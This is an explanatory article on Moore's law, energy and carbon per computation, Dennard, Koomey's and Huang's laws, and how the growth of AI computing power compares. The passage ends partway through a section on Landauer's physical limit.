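# Moore's law, carbon per computation and the growth of AI computing power

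## Units and growth rates

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, first described such a trend in 1965. For decades it stood for the progress of computing as a whole, because smaller transistors also made chips faster, cheaper to use and more energy-efficient. These improvements no longer arrive together. Shrinking a transistor now costs more and brings smaller gains, so engineers have looked for other measures of progress, such as the energy used and greenhouse gases emitted per computation.

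The computing power that companies devote to artificial intelligence has grown far faster than transistor counts ever did. Forecasters extrapolate that growth to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. This trend and Moore's law describe different quantities in different units, though people sometimes call the AI trend a Moore's law for AI or attribute it to Moore's law. Because growth compounds, a small confusion between the two leads to a very large error within a few years.

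### Transistors, chips and process generations

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors, often tens of billions of them. Manufacturers print the same circuit many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into chips. Fitting more transistors into each square millimeter spreads the cost of the wafer over more of them, so each one gets cheaper, as long as the finer process does not cost too much more.

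A process generation, or node, is a manufacturing process together with its design rules. Traditionally, each new generation made the main features of a chip 30% smaller in length and width. A transistor then took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fitted on the same silicon. Companies name the generations in nanometers (billionths of a meter), and until the mid-1990s the name matched a real dimension. *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that it no longer does. No important dimension in Intel's 22-nanometer process of 2011 was 22 nanometers. The gate, which controls the flow of current, was 26 nanometers long, and the silicon fins it controlled were 8 nanometers wide.

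Most AI computation runs on AI accelerators, specialized chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common, followed by Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

### FLOP and FLOP/s

The calculations are mostly additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. One such operation is a FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models whose training took more than a set number of FLOP, so the term now has a legal definition. In the European Commission's text, *Article 3* defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which is slightly broader than the engineering definition.

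A FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate, like kilometers and kilometers per hour. Writers often use "FLOPS" for either, which can lead to mistakes. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of five TPU models, avoids the abbreviation for that reason.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's TPU v4 has a peak rate of 275 trillion FLOP/s, so a single chip at full speed would need 36 years, and a thousand chips would need 13 days. But measurements by Schneider and colleagues across Google's data centers imply that the average TPU v4 performs about 17% of the operations its peak rate would allow, idle time included. At that rate, the thousand chips would take eleven weeks. Any figure for computing power therefore needs a note on whether it refers to rated or actual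 performance.

A FLOP/s figure also needs a number format. A chip can store each number in 32 bits, or reduce computation by using 16, 8 or even 4, at some loss of precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations per second, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Chip speeds are therefore comparable only at the same precision, and part of the past growth in FLOP/s came from switching to lower-precision formats.

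### Energy and emissions

The joule measures an amount of energy. The watt measures power, the rate of using energy, and equals one joule per second. Electricity meters count in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so it uses about one kilowatt-hour every hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerators sold since 2022, puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and buildings also use electricity.

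Dividing FLOP/s by watts cancels the seconds and leaves FLOP per joule, so "performance per watt" and "energy efficiency" are two names for the same quantity. Some sources report the inverse, the energy used for a fixed amount of computation. For example, Schneider and colleagues measured 0.86 kWh per 10^18 FLOP for Google's 2024 TPU v6e, or about 320 billion FLOP per joule.

Converting energy use into climate effects requires one more unit, carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines it as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect as a given amount of another gas, on a chosen measure of climate change and over a chosen period. Countries have agreed to report their totals using warming over 100 years. The period matters because some gases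 trap heat strongly but leave the air quickly. The IPCC also cautions that equal amounts of CO2e do not have equal effects in every respect. A common scale is necessary for measuring emissions from computing because chip factories use fluorinated gases, which warm the climate thousands of times more per kilogram than carbon dioxide does.

Computing causes operational and embodied emissions. Operational emissions come from the electricity that hardware uses while it runs, and equal the kilowatt-hours used times the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and from building the data center. They do not depend on how hard the chip works, so analysts spread them over its service life, which Schneider and colleagues take to be six years. For one TPU v5p, a model from 2023, they count 1,101 kilograms of embodied CO2e,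 of which 585 come from making and transporting the TPU, 299 from its share of the attached host computer, and 218 from its share of the building. Operational emissions over the same six years are about four or about ten times as large, depending on the accounting rule for purchased clean power. Compute carbon intensity (CCI), which the same study introduced to measure carbon per computation, is the sum of operational and embodied emissions divided by the FLOP performed.

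### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Call the yearly factor g. After t years the quantity is g^t times its starting size, and it has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) and converting years to months gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Conversely, a doubling time of T months means an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/T), so doubling every two years is growth of 2^(1/2), or 1.41× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, gives a growth rate of 2.5× a year for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which means a doubling every 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 = 9.1 months. It gives 5× a year for the computation used to train a leading language model, which means a doubling every 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months.

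| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, under Moore's law | 1.41× | 24 months | 5.7× | 32× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 98× | 9,500× |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 3,100× | 9.8 million× |

If two quantities start equal and one grows 5× a year while the other grows 2.5×, the first is twice as large after one year and 1,024 times as large after ten. By then it is also about 300,000 times as large as it would be under Moore's law. Compounding also magnifies measurement errors. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth of training compute. Over ten years, growth of 4× a year multiplies a quantity by about 1 million, and growth of 6× a year multiplies it by about 60 million.

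Two notations are easy to misread. A percentage describes only the increase, so growth of 49% a year means g = 1.49, and growth of 2.5× a year is a rise of 150%. Some authors also count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten: 5× a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The formula provides a quick check on published rates. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, for instance, gives the energy efficiency of leading chips a growth rate of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to only 29% a year, so both numbers cannot describe one trend. Over a decade, efficiency would improve 29-fold at the first rate and 13-fold at the second.

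### Four quantities that people confuse

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors per chip, not the chip's speed or electricity use. Cost matters only because the count is for the chip design at which each transistor is cheapest.

Buyers care about price-performance, the computing power they get per dollar. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the total rated performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. By this measure, price-performance has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It can improve even when individual chips become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar.

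Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak FLOP/s of each chip, the fraction of that peak achieved, and the training time in seconds. As of mid-2026, the largest training compute known to Epoch AI was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which is about 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3.

The compute stock is the combined computing power of all AI chips in existence, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Since such totals are hard to picture, Epoch AI converts them into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had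 sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of these were in operation, if chips take three months to install. Both figures are based on the chips' rated speeds, and their actual output is lower.

The stock is easy to confuse with the flow of new chips added to it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and that the computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. A tripling means that two thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than a year old. If sales held steady, the stock would still grow for years, by the same amount each quarter but at a falling percentage rate, until retirements of old chips matched sales.

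Moore's law alone is therefore a poor guide to the other three quantities. Transistor density contributes to a chip's speed, but Epoch AI also lists better chip architecture and lower-precision arithmetic as contributors. Price-performance depends on prices as well as speed. In early 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought eighteen times the rated performance of a dollar spent on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to satisfy US export rules for China. Part of that gap arose because Google gets its own chips at close to cost, while Nvidia's customers pay a large margin. Training compute depends on how many chips a company can afford and how long it runs them, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. Even if transistors stopped shrinking, companies could still train larger models by buying more of the same chips. The stock depends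 on how many chips factories produce.

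## What Moore's law says and whether it still holds

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at the California chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. Most equipment still used individually packaged transistors, and a typical chip carried a few dozen components. Moore predicted chips with tens of thousands of components, citing cost as the reason.

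### The cheapest number of components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained why the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number of components per chip. Every chip needs a piece of silicon and a package however many components it carries, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But each added component can fail, and a single defect can ruin the chip. As chips become more complex, the yield (the share of chips that work) falls, and the price of the working chips has to cover the rejects.

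A simple model, which is not Moore's own, makes the minimum visible. Suppose every chip costs $10 to make and package, and a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/50). The cost in dollars per working component is then

10 / (n × e^(−n/50))

With 10 components, 82% of the chips work and each component costs $1.22. With 50, 37% work but the cost per component falls to $0.54, its minimum. With 200, fewer than 2% work and the cost rises to $2.73. If engineers reduce defects until the 50 in the exponent becomes 1,000, the cost per component is lowest at 1,000 components, at under 3 cents.

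In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components in 1975.

This forecast rested on five data points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the products behind them, all made by Fairchild. The first was a single transistor from 1959, followed by chips with 7 components in 1962, about 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. Going from 1 to 58 in six years means a doubling every 12.3 months. Without the transistor, which is not an integrated circuit, the doubling time is 11.8 months. The fit is good, but it covers only three years of chips from one company. Moore later said he "just extrapolated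 this line another decade in time", in a passage reprinted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

### Why one year became two

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, reported that chip complexity had approximately doubled every year, as he had extrapolated. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had increased density about 32-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to the "cleverness" of circuit and device designers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring.

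Cleverness in packing components closer together had contributed the most, but it was nearly exhausted. The best memory chip of 1975 was so tightly packed that Moore expected at most another factor of four from this source. From then on, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, which together had produced a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months. Moore suggested that the overall rate would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this forecast is the origin of the two-year figure. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from the Intel executive David House and refers to chip performance, which grew faster than the transistor count because smaller transistors also switched faster.

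In his 1975 talk, Moore also changed the quantity he measured. In 1965 he had used the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. In 1975 he plotted the number on the most complex chips on the market. People have since used "Moore's law" for the number of transistors on a chip, the number per square millimeter and the falling cost of each one. For decades all three improved together and the difference hardly mattered, but now it does.

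### Transistors per chip

The growth in transistor count has held up best. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Nvidia says Rubin, its 2026 GPU, has 336 billion. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or about one every 24 months.

Rubin's main circuits occupy two dies (a die is one piece cut from a wafer), each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia connects them inside one package so that they work as one processor. Counting only one die halves Rubin's transistor count, but one halving has little effect over 27 doublings, so the long-run average doubling time moves only to 25 months. The choice matters much more over a few years. A company that goes from one die to two doubles its count without improving its transistors, but to keep doubling it this way, the company needs four dies, then eight. Rubin's predecessor Blackwell, introduced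 in 2024, also used two dies and had 208 billion transistors, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). With the number of dies fixed, the count rose 1.6-fold from Blackwell to Rubin in about two years, which is a doubling time of nearly three years.

Moore's 1965 article already suggested that large systems might be cheaper to build from smaller, separately packaged circuits. Splitting a large die into two smaller ones reduces the loss to defects. But Moore presented smaller circuits as an alternative to putting more components on one chip, so counting a package of several dies as one chip is hard to justify.

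Counting the stacked memory inside Rubin's package would raise its transistor total more than eightfold, since Wccftech reports that the memory adds another 2.5 trillion. Manufacturers make those memory dies in a separate process and stack them twelve high. Including them credits Moore's law with parts that used to sit elsewhere in the computer. Cerebras reached 2.6 trillion transistors with its Wafer Scale Engine 2 by leaving most of a wafer in one piece. That wafer has 84 printed fields with about 31 billion transistors each, made in the same 7-nanometer process that other companies used for ordinary chips, so the record comes from the chip's larger area and not from smaller transistors.

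None of these products meets the 1965 criterion of lowest cost per transistor. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) points out that very large AI chips lose a considerable share of output to defects. Their transistor counts are better evidence of what customers will pay for than of which chip is cheapest to make.

### Transistors per square millimeter

Using larger dies or more of them doesn't increase transistor density. Density doubled about every three years until the mid-1990s, then about every year and a half for a while, and then nearly every two years through most of the 2000s and 2010s. Recent increases have been much smaller.

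The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, started volume production of its 2-nanometer process, N2, in 2025. For N2P, a refinement with the same design rules, TSMC states 1.2 times the logic density and 1.15 times the chip density of N3E, the 3-nanometer process that it brought into volume production in late 2023. Gains of that size every two years would double chip density in about ten years and logic density in about seven and a half. A16, the next process, adds at most another 10% to chip density.

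The two density figures differ because some circuits shrink more readily than others. TSMC's "chip density" assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM (fast memory on the same chip) and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025). SRAM has been the hardest to shrink, but TSMC reported a record SRAM density of about 38 million bits per square millimeter for N2 in 2024. Or-Bach, the chief executive of the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, therefore overstated the problem in writing that SRAM cells had stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometer generation.

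TSMC, Intel and Samsung sell their N2, 18A and SF2 processes as roughly equivalent generations, but node names are not a reliable guide to density. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, published by All About Industries, gives estimates from the analysis firm TechInsights for the densest logic in each process: about 313 million transistors per square millimeter for N2, 238 million for 18A and 231 million for SF2. These estimates depend on the assumed mix of circuits. The densest logic passed 100 million transistors per square millimeter around 2018, so TSMC's figure suggests that density has doubled every four to five years since then. That is faster than the latest step alone suggests, but less than half the traditional pace.

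### Cost per transistor

Moore started from cost, and that is where the trend has broken down. Or-Bach argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometer generation, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. At an engineering conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented data indicating that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm" and that the cost per transistor had stayed flat from one generation to the next. In Google's figures, transistors made at 5 and 3 nanometers are even slightly more expensive, according to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*.

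Since then the cost appears to have started rising. Ten years ago a wafer cost under $5,000. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects press reports of much higher prices for the newest processes. Dividing the price increases by the density gains gives the rough change in price per transistor.

| TSMC process | Reported price per wafer | Chip density, relative to the row above | Implied price per transistor, relative to the row above |
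|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (N3E) | $18,000–20,000 | – | – |
| 2 nm (N2) | about $30,000 | 1.15× | 1.30–1.45× |
| 1.6 nm (A16) | up to $45,000 | 1.07–1.10× | up to 1.36–1.40× |

TSMC does not publish these prices, and the calculation ignores yield. Still, Bajarin gets a similar result from a cost model for large AI chips. In that model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nanometers and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin is more confident that the cost rises than in the exact dollar amounts. The model also uses wafer prices as an input, so its match with the table is weaker support than it looks.

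Chip designers keep moving to new processes anyway, mainly for benefits other than cheaper transistors. TSMC promises that N2P will use 36% less power than N3E at the same speed, and a newer process fits more transistors on a die of the maximum size. According to Bajarin, companies building AI data centers now compare whole systems by output per watt and per dollar. Price-performance has kept rising by Epoch AI's measure even though transistors were not getting cheaper, because newer chips perform more operations per transistor.

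### A schedule the industry set itself

No physical principle makes transistor counts double. In 1965, Moore argued that engineers could raise yields as far as was "economically justified" without new fundamental research. The Caltech professor Carver Mead popularized the name "Moore's law" after the 1975 talk, and companies came to treat the trend as a timetable.

Moore's forecast came true partly because the industry planned around it. A new chipmaking process needs lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and design software, which come from different suppliers and have to be ready together. Suppliers lose sales if they are two years early or two years late. From the 1990s, industry associations therefore published shared roadmaps that set target dimensions for each coming generation and listed unsolved problems. Each chipmaker also assumed that its rivals would keep to the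 schedule, so it had to keep up.

Moore's law has been revised more than once. Moore halved the rate after ten years, despite the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry (Mollick, 2006). The main international roadmap ended in 2016, but individual organizations still publish their own. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that the Belgian research institute imec has redefined Moore's law around the size of a cell, a small standard block of transistors, as cell size becomes more important for density.

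Keeping to the schedule took more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. For chips, it estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This number rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s while density kept growing at about 35% a year, so productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. At the later productivity, the research staff of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to double density, instead of two. The researchers also worked on speed, power use and new kinds of chips, so the estimate probably overstates the effort that went into density alone, but only a very large correction would reverse the finding that productivity fell.

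Factories have also become so expensive that few companies can still afford to build them. Under Rock's law, an old rule of thumb, the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the 5-nanometer generation and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Part of the increase comes from changes to the transistor and its power supply that make much of the existing equipment useless. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found a comparable rate of increase at TMSC's site in Arizona, where spending per wafer of monthly capacity rose by 38% to 55% between the 5- and 3-nanometer plants.

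### Whether Moore's law is dead

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared Moore's law dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, replied that it was alive. Nvidia was defending the prices of its new graphics cards, and Intel wanted customers for its factories. They were also talking about different quantities. Huang complained that wafers had become so expensive that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money. Gelsinger was counting transistors per package, which Intel aims to raise to one trillion by 2030. Nvidia's Rubin has a third of that number, or well over a trillion if its memory is included.

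Those who call the law dead can cite the 1965 article, in which Moore expected the number of components on a chip to grow because that made each one cheaper. Without that incentive, the number rises only as long as some customers are willing to spend more, and Bajarin thinks the most advanced processes would have faced a much firmer limit without demand from AI. Critics can also object that people revise the law's doubling time and definition whenever the data don't fit, so it can't be proved wrong and predicts nothing.

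Defenders of the law reply that it always depended on more than shrinking. Moore's own breakdown in 1975 gave more credit to clever design than to finer lines, and when Intel fell behind schedule in the 2010s, its chief executive Brian Krzanich cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent. Defenders can also point to many failed predictions of the law's end. The industry once planned to introduce extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints with much shorter wavelengths, at the 65-nanometer generation, but it arrived more than a decade late. In the meantime, engineers used the old machines to print single layers in several exposures, and logic density kept doubling about every two years. In its review of the main chip conference of 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that improvements had "slowed to a crawl" but also recalled in the same passage how often the doubters had been wrong.

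The figures on cost and density favor Huang. Krzanich's precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because transistors kept getting cheaper after 1975, only more slowly. It is still unclear how much stacking transistors can restore. Intel (2023) demonstrated stacked transistors with their power supply on the back of the chip, and imec expects such designs to become viable at its 0.7-nanometer node. Shrinking transistors put more of them on a wafer for only modestly more processing, but stacking adds processing steps with every layer, so density can rise without the cost per transistor falling. Flash memory, the storage in phones and laptops, is an encouraging example because its makers stack more than 200 layers and keep the cost down by etching through many of them at once. Logic circuits need a different pattern in each layer, which rules out most of that saving. They also run hot. In 1965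 Moore dismissed the heat problem because integrated circuits are flat and have a cooling surface close to every component, an advantage that a stack of logic layers loses.

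## Energy per computation

Heat also limits flat chips. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the number of transistors that can work at once depends on how much energy each one uses when it switches. For about thirty years, shrinking transistors cut that energy steeply, so engineers could keep adding transistors and raising clock speeds.

### Dennard scaling

In a transistor, the voltage on the gate determines whether current flows through the channel beneath it. Shrinking the transistor at the same voltage strengthens the electric field inside it, and the gate starts to lose control of the channel. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid this. They divided the voltage and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulation under the gate, by the same factor k,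 and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by k. The field is voltage divided by distance, so it stayed the same.

The effect on heat follows from the formula for the power that a circuit uses in switching:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance, the charge a circuit stores per volt, is proportional to the circuit's area divided by the thickness of its insulation. Area shrinks by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The square of the voltage falls by k². To switch, the transistor has to move a charge equal to capacitance times voltage. That charge is k² times smaller and the current is k times smaller, so switching takes k times less time and the frequency can rise by k. Relative to the old circuit, the power of the new one is

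(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The area of the circuit has also fallen to 1/k² of what it was, so power per unit area is unchanged. A chip full of smaller, faster transistors therefore needs no better cooling than the old chip.

Energy per switch falls even faster, by a factor of k³, because it equals capacitance times voltage squared. In a traditional process generation, k is about 1.4, which cuts the energy per switch to roughly a third. With a new generation every two years, the number of switches per joule would double about every 16 months.

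Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors with k = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 micrometers to 1. The current-voltage curves of the two sizes nearly matched once the team rescaled them by five. Wires scaled less well because a wire's resistance rises as it gets thinner, so signals on long wires did not speed up along with the transistors.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard's scaling rules, because a chip that got hotter with every added transistor would eventually melt. Transistor counts have kept growing in the twenty years since the rules stopped working because designers changed how chips use their transistors.

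### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. As the gate voltage drops below the threshold at which the transistor turns on, the current falls exponentially, by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. This rate depends on temperature and does not improve when the transistor shrinks. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, the current can fall by a factor of 100,000 between the threshold and zero. Halving the threshold to 0.15 volts reduces that factor to about 300, so about 300 times as much current leaks. Dennard and colleagues warned in 1974 that this behavior "does not scale as desired", though they worried mainly about memory chips.

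At first the leakage was too small to matter. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that it was about 0.01% of switching power when transistor features measured one micrometer, and about 10% at 100 nanometers, which manufacturers reached in the early 2000s. Industry forecasters at the time expected leakage to exceed switching power before 2010. It did not, partly because chipmakers largely stopped lowering the threshold voltage and adopted FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and which leak far less. In one measurement from 2014, leakage accounted for under 2% of a processor's energy use. Leakage ended Dennard scaling because limiting it meant keeping the voltage up, and processors still run at about 0.7 volts.

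The power formula gives the cost of a fixed voltage.

| Change when dimensions shrink by k | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k | 1/k |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Power per area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per area if k = 1.4 | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

Continuing to raise clock speeds at a fixed voltage would have doubled heat per area with every generation, so designers held clock speeds roughly flat. Nvidia's H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than a fast desktop processor from 2005. At a fixed clock speed, heat per area still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation if all transistors are equally active, so a growing share of them must be idle at any moment.

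With faster clocks ruled out, manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Many slow cores can use less energy than one fast core because a circuit can run at a lower voltage if it switches more slowly. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, describes an experimental Nvidia AI chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so each operation should take about a fifth as much energy at the lowest setting as at the highest. But the clock is then almost twelve times slower, so the buyer needs almost twelve times as many chips for the same output. The approach also requires work that divides into many independent pieces, as the matrix multiplications in AI do.

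Specialized chips save energy on the steps that surround the arithmetic. In a general-purpose processor, an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which the addition itself takes 0.03. The rest goes into fetching, decoding and scheduling the instruction. A specialized instruction does more arithmetic each time one is fetched. In Dally's figures for an older GPU process, fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules. The arithmetic then takes 1.5 picojoules for a simple multiply-and-add and 110 for a matrix instruction.

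### Koomey's law

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per unit of electricity doubles at regular intervals. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, collected data on computers from ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, to the laptops and servers of 2009. For each machine, they divided the computations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. They took most of the performance data from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus and included only machines with measured power use.

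Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, and every 1.52 years for personal computers. Both rates are a little slower than the 1.33 years that ideal Dennard scaling would give. But Dennard scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, faster than over the whole period. Designers of tube computers had a different reason to save power, which was that heat made the tubes fail.

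The method applies to computers running at full load. Most office computers and many servers of the time were idle for much of the day, and their electricity use depended largely on how well they powered down. Koomey later reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency in typical use had been improving faster than efficiency at full load. Efficiency also varied two- to threefold between machines of the same year, so the trend is reliable over decades but not over two or three years.

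That is one reason the slowdown was hard to see at first. In 2011, a single line still fitted 63 years of data well. By 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*, Koomey and a co-author had concluded that the trend had slowed from about 2000 and that a doubling now took 2.5 years. Arm's *Performance Per Watt is the New Moore’s Law* gives 2.6 years, and Ho and colleagues cite 2.7. Over a decade, doubling every 2.6 years rather than every 1.6 multiplies efficiency by 14 instead of 76. Arm, which designs the processors in most mobile phones, attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, after which designers "had to work for energy efficiency" that shrinking transistors had once provided automatically.

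### Huang's law

AI chips seem to have escaped this slowdown. In 2020 a *Wall Street Journal* column adopted the name "Huang's law", after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for the observation that AI chips more than double in performance every two years (The Chip Letter, *There's a new law going on*). Nvidia's own figures show much faster growth, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on AI tasks for its K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for its H100 in 2022. That is a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling every year. Dally divides this gain into four parts.

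| Source of the gain, K20X to H100 | Factor | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 4.0 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing processes, from 28 to 5 nanometers | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,000× | 10.0 |

Number formats contributed most. The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, and the H100 can use 8-bit ones. A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. Multiplying numbers a quarter as long therefore takes about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Memory and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, which is why using numbers with half as many bits on a given chip usually doubles its speed rather than quadrupling it.

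This source of gains can run out, because newer chips already offer 4-bit arithmetic and two more halvings would leave only a single bit. Precision suffers well before that. Dally calculates that rounding to the nearest 4-bit integer can cause an error of 33%. Spacing the 16 available values logarithmically reduces the worst error to 9%, and giving each small group of numbers its own scale helps further. These methods make very short numbers usable for more tasks, but they don't allow any more halvings.

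The factor for sparsity comes partly from how Nvidia counts operations. If two of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip skips the operations on those zeros, but Nvidia still counts them as done. Models without this pattern of zeros get no benefit, and Epoch AI leaves this factor out when it rates chips.

Better manufacturing accounts for only 2.5×, which is a doubling every seven and a half years. In the Nvidia blog article *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt presents this as a break with the era when engineers could rely on smaller transistors. The 2.5× figure probably understates manufacturing's contribution, though. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, up from 7 billion in the K20X, and the circuits behind the complex instructions need those extra transistors.

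Huang's law also describes speed per chip, and the chips' power use has risen. Nvidia rated the K20X at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so performance per watt grew about 340-fold. Excluding the gains from number formats and sparsity, it grew about 11-fold, doubling every three years, close to the 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs using only 32-bit numbers. For a fixed kind of arithmetic, AI chips have followed the slower version of Koomey's law all along.

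### The physical floor

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. The laws of thermodynamics do not allow that loss of disorder unless at least as much disorder appears elsewhere, as heat. The minimum is

k × T × ln 2

where k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) it comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

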